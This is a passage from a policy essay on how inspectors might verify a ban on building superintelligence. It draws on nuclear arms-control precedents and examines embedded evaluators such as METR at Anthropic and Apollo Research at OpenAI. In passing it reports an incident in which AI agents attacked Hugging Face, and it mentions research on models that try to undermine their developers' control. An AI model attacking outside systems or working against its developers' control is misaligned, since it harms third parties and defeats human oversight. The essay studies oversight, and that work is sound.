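Suppose an inspector starts with a 60% chance that the company is building an assistant and a 10% chance of each other aim. Suppose also that the chance of seeing both of the last two features is 1% for an assistant or a scientific tool, 2% for a military system, 20% for safety research and 50% for superintelligence. Then:

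P(superintelligence | both features) = 0.05 ÷ (0.006 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 63%

There would still be a 25% chance that the work was safety research. That explanation is hard to rule out because a team that wants to know whether an AI can safely improve its successor may have to let it try. But the experiment could produce superintelligence whatever the team wanted. Article II of the NPT makes no exception for nuclear explosives meant for digging canals, and a ban could likewise forbid this experiment whatever the motive.

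The calculation also assumes that the company has only one aim. A missile carries one payload at a time, but a company can sell an assistant now to pay for superintelligence later. So proof that the assistant is a real product would hardly reduce the chance that the company also wants superintelligence.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

The Agency's analysts can work backwards from a finished weapon because several countries have built one. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence, so nobody can say for certain which steps lead to it. Better memory, planning or coding might each turn out to matter, but each also improves products, and no known research step serves superintelligence alone.

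A developer may also create abilities it did not seek. An enrichment plant does not produce a bomb by accident, but a model trained to write software may also become good at breaking into computers. The chance that a developer builds superintelligence therefore has two parts:

P(built) = P(sought) × P(built | sought) + P(not sought) × P(built | not sought)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is seeking superintelligence. If it is, it has a 20% chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, it has a 5% chance of building superintelligence anyway. (These figures are invented, and many people would put the 5% much lower.) The total chance is 2% + 4.5% = 6.5%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the case where the company had no such aim. An inspector would therefore need to test the models even after learning what the managers intended.

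Testing would have to start well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally.

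South Africa's account of its weapons was credible largely because inspectors could compare the uranium that remained with the amount its plant could have made. If a developer admitted to having a forbidden model and deleted it, no similar comparison could prove that no copies were left. Inspectors could destroy or monitor the chips needed to run a copy, but ordinary models would need the same chips.

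Finally, some companies openly say they aim to build superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs the next year. Such names don't prove intent, because they also attract investors and researchers. Nearly every company would drop this language once a ban took effect, whether or not it had changed its plans. Inspectors would learn more by checking whether the company had also reassigned the team, cancelled chip orders and rewritten its research plan.

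### Approving the work in advance

Many of these difficulties come from trying to determine a project's purpose after it has started. Section T of the 2015 Iran deal banned some weapons-related work and allowed other work only with prior approval. The draft treaty's list of approved training methods takes a similar approach, which governments could extend to the use of AI in research.

Rules could, for example, forbid a developer from letting a model train its successor without a person approving each main step, and require approval for agents that run smaller experiments. A company that did either without permission would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. Inspectors would still need to detect the work, but they would no longer have to rule out four other possible aims.

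The list would quickly go out of date because AI methods can change within months. Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements on dual-use technology have to adapt as the technology changes. A company would also have to describe a valuable idea to officials before trying it. The United States once rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty partly to protect this kind of commercial information. Governments might accept more disclosure if they thought superintelligence was dangerous enough, but companies would still object.

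### Evaluators who work inside the company

Inspectors stationed at a company could see its records as they accumulate. There is a precedent in START I, a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors from the other country stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item. Guards at a gate could not keep a model on site in the same way, so inspectors at an AI company would need to be inside, watching the computers and talking to staff.

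Some companies now allow a limited version of this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It also said that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

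The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo's are described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026).

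| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for an agreed set of questions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
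| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories, including model architecture | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

METR did its study of automated research at Anthropic under less generous terms. METR noted that the company could redact any non-public information and could decline individual requests. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The October terms look better for publication, but the category covering model architecture could still hide a lot of evidence about what a company is trying to build.

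At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The nuclear equivalent would be an inspector who needed Iran's permission to report what an Iranian engineer had said. The rule does guard against mistakes and careless remarks. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so they could draw their own conclusions if OpenAI declined often.

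Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Such messages help in judging purpose because people often explain in casual messages why they are doing something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

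None of these evaluators is assigned to find out whether the company it evaluates is seeking superintelligence. Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR's work at Anthropic came closest to what a treaty inspector would need, because it covered training compute, internal models and the role of AI in research.

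Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to AI company employees, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A treaty could fix the lack of authority by giving inspectors a legal right to stay, and it could also fund more inspectors. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because few people understand the most advanced models and many of them know each other. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods would help a little.

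Voluntary access may still be a useful start. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI that governments can expand quickly. Gyges worries that a weak arrangement could instead serve as an excuse to avoid real oversight. Both outcomes seem possible, and much depends on whether governments give outside evaluators powers that companies cannot withdraw.

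Someone outside the company would also need to see the redacted evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Under a treaty, a few cleared inspectors from different countries could examine the full evidence and keep a secure copy. The copy would protect against a loss like that of the Agency's South African records.

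### A developer that postpones the decision

Resident evaluators would have the most trouble with a company that was hedging. Such a company might build general agents, automate much of its research and buy more chips than it needs, while keeping each training run legal. Its managers might truthfully say that they had not decided to build superintelligence. They might want to be ready in case a rival broke the ban, or just to sell better products.

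After deciding to build a weapon, a nuclear hedger still has to enrich material and assemble a device. The corresponding step at an AI company might be to give its existing agents a new instruction and all of the spare chips. Suppose the company then needed four months to build a forbidden system. Outsiders who took six months to notice would have no warning. If a resident evaluator noticed within a month, governments would have at least three months to respond.

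The four-month figure is a guess, and a realistic one would depend on what slows AI research once AI does most of it. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders therefore lack some of the evidence they most need to estimate their warning time.

Governments could try to lengthen the warning time without knowing what the managers will decide. The 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment whether or not its leaders wanted a bomb, and a treaty could similarly limit a developer's spare chips or keep its automated researchers off its largest clusters. These limits would also slow companies that only want to sell a better assistant.
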